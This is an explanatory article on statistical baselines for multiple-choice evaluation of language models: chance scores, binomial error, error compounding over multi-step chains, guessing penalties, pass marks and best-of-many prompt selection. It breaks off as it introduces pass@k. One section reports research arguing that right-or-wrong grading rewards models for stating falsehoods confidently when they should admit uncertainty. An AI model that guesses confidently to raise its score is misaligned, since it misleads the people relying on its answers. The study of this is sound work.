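# Chance-level and fixed-accuracy baselines in multiple-choice evaluation, and how errors multiply along a chain

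## Guessing, fixed accuracy and the multiplication rule

Each question in a multiple-choice test comes with a short list of possible answers, normally one right and the rest wrong. Researchers use sets of these questions, called benchmarks, to measure language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The answers are easy to mark exactly, but anyone can get some right by guessing, so a raw score means little until it is compared with the score expected from guessing. A related calculation applies to tasks in which many steps must go right in a row. Even if each step is likely to succeed, the chance of finishing without a mistake can be very small.

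### The chance score

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice item as a question with one correct answer and k − 1 wrong options. Accuracy is the share of items that a test-taker gets right. Someone who picks uniformly at random gets an item right with probability 1/k, which *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, uses as its random baseline. The guesser's expected accuracy, called the chance score, is therefore 50% for true/false questions, 25% with four options and 10% with ten. It does not depend on the answer key, so a uniform guesser would still expect 25% on a four-option test where every right answer was C.

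When a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, its chance score is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options in each. For four questions with 2, 4, 4 and 5 options, it is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2)/4 = 0.30. (Averaging the number of options and then inverting gives 1/3.75, or 0.27, which is too low.) *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) reports a chance score of 0.28, calculated this way, for exam questions set at Tel Aviv University between 2001 and 2018. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, scored 56.71% and 61.53% on the multiple-choice questions, well above chance. Two much smaller models, LLaMA 3 8B and Mathstral 7B, scored 31.01% and 21.94%, and neither was significantly above chance.

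When questions also differ in format, the chance baseline is the sum of each question's expected marks. Vietnam's school-leaving examination has four-option questions worth 0.25 points each, short-answer questions, and groups of four true/false statements. Examiners mark each group as a whole, and none to four correct answers score 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. A candidate who flips a coin for each statement expects (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00)/16 = 0.306 points per group. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated the expected score from guessing for each subject's paper. In mathematics, a guesser expects 0.75 points from twelve four-option questions, 1.225 from four groups of statements and nothing from the short answers, for a total of 19.75% of the ten points available. In five other subjects the figure is 27.25%.

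The chance score is an expected value, and models can score below it for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that a model can fall below the guessing baseline because it gets no credit for answers in the wrong format. Unanswerable questions can lower the baseline itself. In *Seeking in Space*, a random guesser never declines to answer, so it scores zero on the questions that have no answer, and its overall score drops from 28.0 to 26.2.

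Researchers often rescale accuracy to compare tests with different chance scores. Chance-adjusted accuracy is (accuracy − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance score, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Claude 3.5's 61.53% on the Tel Aviv questions becomes (0.6153 − 0.28)/0.72, or about 0.47. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. On a question with k options, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1/(k − 1). Some exams use the same arithmetic to penalize guessing. The adjustment makes little difference near the top of the scale. The leading model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which tracks a graduate-level science test with four options per question, scored 95.45% in September 2026, or 0.94 after adjustment.

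### Responders of fixed accuracy

A fixed-accuracy responder is an imaginary test-taker that answers each question correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. The guesser is the special case where p = 1/k. Probably no real test-taker behaves like this, but the responder's score is easy to calculate under almost any marking rule, including rules that stop counting at the first mistake. That score is a fixed-accuracy baseline.

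One use of these reference scores is to set a floor, below which a result shows no ability. The chance score is the usual floor, but it can be too low. Nguyen and colleagues found that answering "true, true, false, false" for every group of statements, without reading them, beat independent coin-flipping on 18 of 20 Vietnamese exams. That pattern appeared in the official keys 14.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a balanced key. They therefore treat a score on the true/false part that is at or below the score from this fixed pattern as evidence of no competence.

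Comparing a real result with a known one doesn't imply that either is good enough. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and is meaningful mainly relative to other models' scores. The other model can be hypothetical. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, for example, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) plotted real models against an imaginary one that has 99% accuracy on each step.

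An examiner chooses a pass mark in advance and passes everyone who scores at or above it. Probability cannot determine what the mark should be, but the examiner can use it to calculate how often responders with a given accuracy will pass. With 20 four-option questions and a pass mark of 10, about 1.4% of pure guessers pass, and about 59% of responders whose true accuracy is 50%.

### How far luck can carry a guesser

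Those percentages come from the binomial distribution. If a responder answers N questions, each correctly with probability p, the probability of exactly x right answers is

C(N, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(N − x),

where C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose which x questions come out right. The average number right is Np. The typical distance of the accuracy from p, its standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/N).

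For a guesser on 100 four-option questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 percentage points, and about 95% of guessers score between 17% and 33%. On 10,000 questions the standard error is 0.43 points, and about 95% score between 24.2% and 25.8%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Guessers are therefore more likely to get high scores on short tests. Roughly one in ten gets 40% or more on 20 questions, compared with fewer than one in a thousand on 100 questions.

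In the Tel Aviv study, Gabay and colleagues sampled 200 questions, of which about 170 would be multiple-choice if the sample matched the full collection. The formula then gives a standard error of about 3.4 points around the chance level of 0.28. LLaMA's 31.01% is less than one standard error above chance, and Mathstral's 21.94% is a little under two below. The researchers put each question to each model five times, but the 850 answers per model don't count as 850 separate questions because, as Miller points out, repeated answers to one question are not independent draws. Answers to related questions may not be independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

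A common 95% interval, the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails on small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width even though the true accuracy may be below 100%. Even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0 and 1. Testing against chance is easier because p is known and the binomial formula gives exact probabilities.

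### Multiplying along a chain

So far, each question has been scored separately. In a chain, the score depends on several answers or steps all being right. In a long calculation, for example, an error at any step makes the result wrong.

The probability that two steps both succeed is the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. If the steps are independent, the first step's success doesn't change the second's probability, so when each step succeeds with probability p, both succeed with probability p × p. Each further step multiplies this by p again, so n steps all succeed with probability p^n.

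| Step accuracy p | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶⁰³ |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule in terms of the error rate ε = 1 − p and proves that (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn). The two are nearly equal when ε is small, so the chance of a flawless chain then depends almost entirely on εn, the expected number of errors. When εn = 1, that chance is about e^(−1), or 37%, which is why the value 0.37 appears twice.

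Engineers knew the multiplication rule long before anyone applied it to language models. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the mathematician Robert Lusser derived it while investigating failures of the German V-1 missile. Under this rule, the reliability of components in series is the product of their separate reliabilities. In the standard illustration, from *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952), a missile with 50 components that are each 99% reliable works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time.

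The multiplication rule fits recent models well on separate exam questions. Eltahir and colleagues grouped questions from existing benchmarks and measured how often a model answered a whole group correctly. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of single questions correctly, which predicts 79.4% (0.955^5) for groups of five. The best model's rate for those groups was 78.7%. On GPQA, the single-question figure was 88.7% and the group figure was 55.4%, against a predicted 54.9%. A pure guesser would get all five four-option questions right about once in a thousand tries. However, a model could answer these questions one at a time, and steps that build on each other's results are a harder test of the rule.

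### Horizon length and the average run

The table can also be read backwards: given p, how long can a chain be before the chance of success falls to some level s? Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon length, usually with s = 0.5. It is about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When p is close to 1 the formula is nearly ln(2)/(1 − p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. On an ordinary benchmark the same improvement, from 99% to 99.9%, would look like less than one point. A stricter s shortens the horizon by a constant factor: under this model, tasks that succeed 80% of the time are about a third as long as tasks that succeed half the time, whatever p is.

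At per-step accuracy p, a responder gets an average of p/(1 − p) steps right before its first error. This is the sum p + p² + p³ + …, because a run has at least j correct steps with probability p^j. The average is 9 steps at 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. It exceeds the 50% horizon because a few very long runs pull it up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this average in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* when they write that a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after only 100 steps. At that error rate, only 37% of runs reach 99 correct steps.

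### Three assumptions

These formulas hold only if accuracy is constant, steps are independent and no error is repaired. Sinha and colleagues state all three assumptions before deriving the horizon length. They present the derivation as an illustration because their own experiments later contradict it.

Constant accuracy means that every step is equally hard and that accuracy does not change as the chain goes on. A single hard step can make the formula inaccurate. If 99 steps are certain to succeed and one succeeds half the time, the average accuracy is 0.995 and the formula predicts that the chain will succeed 61% of the time, but it actually succeeds 50% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) reports uneven accuracy on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where most steps had almost no errors but a few went wrong more than half the time.

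Independence means that success on one step carries no information about the next. It fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half, for an average of 99%. At 300 steps, p^n predicts 5% success, but the true figure is 50% because the model completes all the easy tasks. Independence also fails when one error makes the next more likely, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon*. These further errors lower the average step accuracy without themselves reducing the chance of a flawless chain, which the first error has already ruled out. Using that average in p^n therefore underestimates the chance of success.

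Engineers can address the no-recovery assumption more directly than the others. Meyerson and colleagues had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. A plain chain would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of a flawless run. Their system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the vote picks the wrong answer with probability of about ((1 − p)/p)^k. At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system did finish without error. But voting needs mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. *LEAD* found that errors on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping were so consistent that no number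 of votes would have removed them.

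## An exam with pass marks and penalties for guessing

Someone who guesses every answer on an exam of four-option questions expects to score 25%. If the pass mark is 60%, they can still pass by luck when the exam is short. The binomial formula gives their chance of passing.

| Questions | Right answers needed | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 6 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.09% |

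Out of 1,000 guessers, about 104 would pass the five-question version, 20 the ten-question version and one the twenty-question version. Guessers do better when there are fewer options, and a quarter of them would reach 60% on 20 true/false questions.

### What a raw score of 60% implies

Most candidates know some of the answers. Suppose a candidate knows a share x of them and guesses the rest at random. The expected raw score is then

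x + (1 − x)/4.

Setting this equal to 0.60 gives x = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47. A candidate with average luck can therefore pass by knowing 47% of the answers and getting the other 13 points from guesses. An examiner who wants the pass mark to correspond to knowing 60% of the answers should set it at 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%.

Luck still affects who passes. On the 20-question exam, a candidate who knows eight answers must guess at least four of the other 12 correctly, and passes 35% of the time. A candidate who knows ten answers passes 76% of the time. If the examiner raises the pass mark to 14, a candidate who knows 12 answers still fails more than a third of the time.

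The calculation assumes that a candidate either knows an answer or has no idea. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Candidates can often rule out some options without knowing the answer. Someone who knows no answers but can eliminate two wrong options on every question will score 50% on average, and the formula would imply that they know a third of the answers. Misinformation has the opposite effect, because a candidate who firmly believes a wrong answer will choose it and do worse than a guesser. The 47% is therefore a rescaled score and only a rough guide to how many answers someone knows.

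### The penalty for a wrong answer

Kelly (1915), *The Kansas silent reading test*, was an early printed multiple-choice test. According to The Japan Times' *Model T testing in the Internet age* (2011), American schools still use its format, with one right answer per question and a time limit. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules for language models, credits Kelly's 1916 work with number-right scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise.

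Critics objected that this rewarded guessing. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, recounts that many educators regarded points from guessing as ill-gotten. They also thought multiple-choice scores were too high, because the same material produced lower scores in fill-in-the-blank tests. Their remedy, the "correction for guessing", subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question,

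score = R − W/(k − 1).

By the middle of the century, researchers were checking whether correcting for guessing made scores more valid. In *A Note on the Validity of Scores Corrected for Guessing*, Lord (1950) compared number-right scores with scores that deducted a quarter of a point per error, the penalty for five-option questions. The data came from a figure-classification test taken by first-year midshipmen at the US Naval Academy.

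Barrow (2015), in *Outer space*, derives the penalty that makes a guesser's expected score zero. On a question with k options, a guesser gains one point with probability 1/k and loses the penalty with probability (k − 1)/k. The two cancel on average when the penalty is 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 of a point for four options and a full point for true/false questions. Individual scores still vary. Barrow shows that the variance of a guesser's score is 1/(k − 1) per question, so the total on 20 four-option questions is typically about 2.6 points above or below zero. Frary warns that many people wrongly believe this correction removes the gains from lucky guesses.

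If nobody leaves a blank, the corrected score is the same thing as chance-adjusted accuracy. Let N be the number of questions and A = R/N the accuracy. Every answer that is not right is wrong, so W = N − R, and dividing the corrected score by N gives

A − (1 − A)/(k − 1) = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

The right-hand side is also the formula for x, the share of answers known under the "know or guess" model. Because it rises in a straight line with A, the correction can't change the order of candidates who answer every question. It also can't change which of them pass if the examiner converts the pass mark too, from 12 right answers out of 20 to 9.33 corrected points. If the examiner requires 12 corrected points, candidates need 14 right answers, and this higher pass mark reduces a guesser's chance of passing from about one in 1,000 to three in 100,000.

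The corrected score and chance-adjusted accuracy are no longer equivalent when a candidate leaves questions blank. In one of Frary's examples, a candidate answers 25 of 50 five-option questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The corrected score is 25 − 12/4 = 22 points, or 44%. Chance-adjusted accuracy, with blanks counted as errors, is 37.5%, because it also deducts a quarter of a point for each blank.

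In *MuseBench*, the test of audiovisual art, questions have four to eight options, so a wrong answer loses between 1/3 of a point, with four options, and 1/7, with eight. On questions with a single right answer, *MuseBench* reports an adjusted score of 0.02% for random guessing, close to the intended zero. GLM-4.5v scored −4.34% on the single-answer questions about video games, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark's overall accuracy is not adjusted for guessing, and it also includes questions with several right answers. Random guessing finds the exact set of right answers on 6.04% of those questions and scores 13.55% on the whole test.

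### When a guess is worth making

With the penalty, a candidate who has probability p of getting a question right gains p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) points on average by answering it. This is zero for a blind guess, where p is 1/k, and positive whenever p is higher, as it is after eliminating even one wrong option. Frary gives the example of a candidate who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions. By guessing among the remaining options, this candidate would average five right answers and ten wrong ones, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

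For years, exam instructions nevertheless told candidates not to guess. The psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out in 1967 that candidates who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able ones who followed it. Most later instructions encouraged candidates to guess if they could eliminate at least one option. Some candidates still leave questions blank because they are timid or think guessing will lower their scores. Frary argues that any case for the penalty must take into account the harm to these candidates.

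How often this happens is less clear. Frary cites studies in which people returned to questions they had skipped and beat chance. But a large experiment by Angoff and Schrader in 1984 found no such effect, though a later reanalysis disputed part of their conclusion. This matters because, as Frary explains, Lord proved that corrected scores estimate ability better if candidates would otherwise have guessed at random on the questions they skip. If they would have done better than chance, corrected scores partly measure their willingness to take risks.

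Frary judged the correction's benefits and harms to be small in most studies. He recommended considering it for tests that many candidates cannot finish and for very difficult tests with low pass marks, because number-right scoring would lead people to guess on many questions in both cases. He thought the correction was usually inappropriate in classrooms, where few students are completely ignorant of the material.

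### Changing the rule, changing the ranking

*Check The Scoreboard* tested whether such rules would change the ranking of AI models. The researchers gave 31 language models 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects), but left three slow models out of SuperGPQA. They compared number-right scoring with six alternatives, each with its own instructions. The table shows the rules for a four-option question and how closely each ranking on ARC agreed with the number-right ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The guesser's scores are calculated from the rules.

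| Scheme | Rule | Most a guesser can expect | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based marking | Right/wrong: 1/0 at low confidence, 2/−2 at medium, 3/−6 at high | 0.25 out of 3 | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0 | 0.94 |
| Personal point allocation | Score based on the probability given to each option | Depends on scaling | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 for success on the first, second, third or fourth try | 0.50 | 0.86 |
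| Elimination | Share of wrong options eliminated, or 0 if the right one goes too | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalty | 1/3 for each wrong option eliminated, −1 for the right one | 0 | 0.80 |

The chance score depends on the marking rule as well as on the number of options. Under the elimination rule, for example, someone who strikes out two of four options at random keeps the correct answer half the time and scores 2/3 when they do, for an average of 1/3. A score of 0.33 would be above chance on an ordinary four-option test, but under this rule it is no better than random elimination.

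Negative marking and confidence-based marking barely changed the ranking. Rewording the number-right instructions gave an agreement of 0.93, so these two schemes moved models no more than a change of phrasing did. Negative marking had little effect because a model that never abstains gets a corrected score that depends only on its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 98.1% under number-right scoring, which implies 97.5% after the penalty, and its actual score under negative marking was 97.5%.

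Abstaining can lower a model's score. Command R+, which abstained more often than any other model, scored 89.0% on ARC under number-right scoring. The same answers would have scored about 85.3% under negative marking, but it scored 82.2%. It probably abstained on some questions that it would have answered correctly, as Frary's timid candidates did. This comparison is rough because the instructions differed and the researchers ran each test only once. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 86.3% to 94.0% under negative marking, so its answers must have changed, because a penalty cannot raise the score of the same answers.

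The elimination schemes, answer-until-correct scoring and personal point allocation changed the models' rankings more. *Check The Scoreboard* interprets this as evidence that these methods measure different abilities, such as reasoning by elimination or correcting a mistake. Answer-until-correct scoring agreed best overall with LLM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

Some of the changes in ranking may come from noise or formatting errors. On ARC, the top 13 models were within 1.4 points of each other under number-right scoring, and each score had a standard error of about half a point, so small changes could reorder them. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 88.5% to 14.2% under elimination scoring and to zero under personal point allocation. A model that knows most of the answers should not score zero, so it most likely failed to follow the answer format.

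### Right-or-wrong grading and confident errors

Under number-right scoring, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a test-taker should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain and one that always guesses. The second gets the higher score because a guess has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If developers train and select models to do well on such tests, they reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

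"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the confidence t it needs before answering. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The traditional correction for guessing on a question with k options is the special case t = 1/k. With four options, it makes answering worthwhile for anyone more than 25% sure, so it would do little to discourage confident errors. Several exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

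Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of the scoring rule on four models from 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy, the usual measure, from 49% to 42%, but raised the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%.

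Stating the rule in the question removed the conflict. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.18 alone and 0.30 with the consistency check. With no penalty, the instructions were to make a best guess, so the researchers had the model choose between its two answers instead of abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time, even though the instructions included how confident a model should be before answering.

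The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks like an improvement can depend on the scoring rule. It doesn't measure how much past benchmarks contributed to current models' tendency to guess, which would require training comparable models under different rules. The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic of right-or-wrong grading, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

### Setting a pass mark for people

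A penalty determines what a guess is worth, but examiners still have to choose the pass mark. The National Council on Measurement in Education calls this process standard setting (NCME, 2025).

An influential method for setting pass marks dates from a 1971 book chapter by William Angoff, and the version that became standard appeared there in a footnote. Expert judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates, averaged over the judges. If the average estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the pass mark is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

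The imagined candidate resembles a fixed-accuracy responder, except that the accuracy varies by question. Because this candidate can guess, judges should rarely give an estimate far below 0.25 on a four-option question. The resulting pass mark already includes some credit for guessing, so subtracting points for chance from candidates' scores without adjusting the pass mark would make the exam harder to pass than the judges intended.

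Even a well-chosen pass mark misclassifies some candidates when the test is short. In the five-question example, a candidate who matched the judges' estimates would pass about 70% of the time if the answers were independent, and a pure guesser would pass about 10% of the time.

### Pass marks in tests for dangerous capabilities

AI developers use similar marks to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the knowledge needed to help someone make a biological weapon. They often report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The mark may be a fixed percentage or the score of human experts on the same questions. A developer may treat a score below the mark as evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a score above it as a reason for more tests or stronger safeguards.

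A score close to the pass mark is weak evidence of whether a model's true accuracy is above or below it. If the pass mark is 60% on a test of 100 independent questions, a model with a true accuracy of 55% would still reach it about 18% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 65% would miss it about 12% of the time. Developers who most want to avoid missing a danger can set the mark lower, but this will produce more false alarms.

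The score of human experts is not a fixed standard either, because it can depend on the mix of question formats and on errors in the answer key. On MuseBench, which does not test dangerous capabilities, experts had a chance-adjusted score of 90.98% on questions with one right answer. On questions with several, they found the complete set 78.00% of the time. In a separate check of 320 questions, further expert review changed the official answers to 17 of them.

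The test set-up also affects the model's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on MuseBench, answered 59.11% of all questions correctly when it received a transcript of the sound and 64.62% when it received the audio. With a pass mark of 62%, it would have failed the first version and passed the second. Refusals can have a larger effect in tests of dangerous knowledge. Number-right scoring counts a refusal as an error, so a model that knew the material could fail because it declined to answer. A low score is better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if the testers have also tried a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

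A score above the mark can also mislead. Models can sometimes beat chance without seeing the question, and recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. Frary illustrates the second problem with a list of 1,000 words. Someone who correctly writes 85 of 100 words chosen at random from the list can probably spell about 850 of the 1,000. If the test becomes multiple-choice, scores rise even after the correction for guessing, because people recognize spellings they could not have written. Frary concluded that only an experiment could show by how much. Similarly, matching experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work doesn't establish whether a model can guide someone through that work. Finding out requires a test of the practical task.

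## The best of many guessers on a small test

A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt and on any worked examples in it, so researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result. Reporting the best of many attempts raises the expected score even for random guessing. On 100 four-option questions, one guesser scores 25% on average, but the best of 200 guessers scores about 37% on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) therefore proposes comparing the best of t prompts with the expected best score of t guessers, which it calls the maximum random baseline.

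### Calculating the higher floor

The number of right answers from one guesser follows the binomial distribution. Let F(j) be the probability that a guesser gets at most j of n questions right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most j right only if all of them do, which has probability F(j)^t. The best therefore gets more than j right with probability 1 − F(j)^t. The average of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

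(1/n) × Σ [1 − F(j)^t], summed over j = 0 to n − 1.

With 100 four-option questions, a single guesser gets 36 or fewer right with probability 0.9948. All 200 guessers do so with probability 0.9948^200, or about 0.35, so the best of them has a 65% chance of getting at least 37. Adding up all 100 terms gives an average best score of 37.4. With one guesser (t = 1), the formula gives the ordinary chance score of 25.

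| Four-option questions | Best of 1 | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 40.4% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 27.1% | 28.8% |

The size of the test matters more than the number of prompts. Trying 10 prompts on 20 questions raises the chance baseline more than trying 200 prompts on 100 questions.

The same reasoning gives the probability that luck alone would produce a particular score. Suppose the best of 200 prompts gets 35 out of 100. A single guesser would do that well only 1.6% of the time, but the best of 200 guessers would do that well 96% of the time, so the score is weak evidence of ability. The best prompt would need 42 right answers to bring that 96% below 5%.

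The formula assumes independent guessers, but one model's answers under 200 prompts usually overlap. If the model gave identical answers every time, the best of the 200 prompts would score the same as any other, and the right floor would be 25%. The higher floor is therefore probably too strict for a model whose answers change little with the prompt. It also applies only to the questions used to choose the prompt. If researchers test the chosen prompt once on new questions, they should compare that score with ordinary chance.

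### How often it changes the result

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, OLMo, Falcon and a version of each trained to follow instructions. They compressed the models to four bits per parameter to make the setting harder. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 16 tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied tests for language models, with between 32 and 200 questions per task. Each prompt contained one, two or four worked examples. Each combination of task, model and number of examples was one experiment, for a total of 288, and in each experiment the researchers tried up to 200 random choices of examples.

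The best prompt beat the ordinary chance baseline in 255 experiments, but in 56 of them (22%) it did not beat the higher baseline, which is the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts. Without compression, the share was 15.8%.

Five tasks accounted for 51 of the 56. One was a 100-question test of identifying films from emoji, and three others had 200 questions each. The smallest task, with 32 questions, accounted for none. A small test raises the baseline, but this changes the conclusion only when models score close to chance.

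The researchers found smaller effects when they re-examined published results from stronger models. In one study, which tried ten instructions per task, 3.3% of the above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another fell below the higher floor. In another study, which tried 320 prompt formats on tasks of 1,000 questions, 9.8% of the above-chance results fell below it.

### Predicting performance on new questions

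Yauney and Mimno also asked whether the higher floor helps predict if a prompt will beat chance on new questions. They split each task at random 100 times, each time choosing the best of 200 prompts on three-quarters of the questions and testing it on the rest. The chosen prompt beat ordinary chance on the new questions 73% of the time. The table converts the results to cases per 100.

| Floor used | Prompts above the floor | Of these, failed on new questions | Good prompts rejected |
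|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 17 | 1 or 2 |
| Higher | 63 | 5 | 15 |

The ordinary floor was correct slightly more often overall (82% against 79%) because most prompts were good and it accepted nearly all of them. When the higher floor accepted a prompt, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary floor. The higher floor also had a better AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), which gives equal weight to accepting good prompts and rejecting bad ones.

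This advantage is less clear within individual tasks. Of the 14 tasks with a reported AUROC, the higher floor did better on five, worse on six and equally well on three. The outcome being predicted was also noisy, since there were at most 50 new questions and a pure guesser would beat chance on them nearly half the time. The higher floor is most useful when avoiding false positives matters more than keeping every good prompt.

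### Corrections for scores well above chance

Choosing the best result inflates good scores too, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The top scorer is probably both able and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. Most corrections that researchers proposed in 2026 estimate this inflation and lower the score, instead of raising the chance baseline.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied leaderboards, where the selection is among models. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They rescaled this excess to account for the smaller samples and used it to estimate the leader's luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, subtracting the estimate lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2%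 to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Inflation can be much larger when a search reuses a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They recommend measuring the improvement on questions not used in the search. Using 64 such questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

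Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a similar problem with prompts for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score. Part of that gap may arise because the two scores weight the candidate prompts differently. Their alternative repeatedly splits the questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

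These corrections had not become standard practice by late 2026. Xu and colleagues describe the winner's curse as "largely unexamined in LLM evaluation", and Hu and Tang say that most self-improving systems reuse the same selection questions. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports each model's best score over several prompts, although it also gives the average. Some researchers do give the comparison group the same best-of selection as the method under test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a study of models' internal workings, did this with its random control, which reduced the method's lead on prompts about books from 7.4 to 6.5 on the study's scale.

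### When any right attempt counts

Repeated sampling is a more generous form of selection, in which a model attempts each problem several times and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. The share of problems solved is called coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The formulas below use m for attempts to avoid confusion with the number of options.

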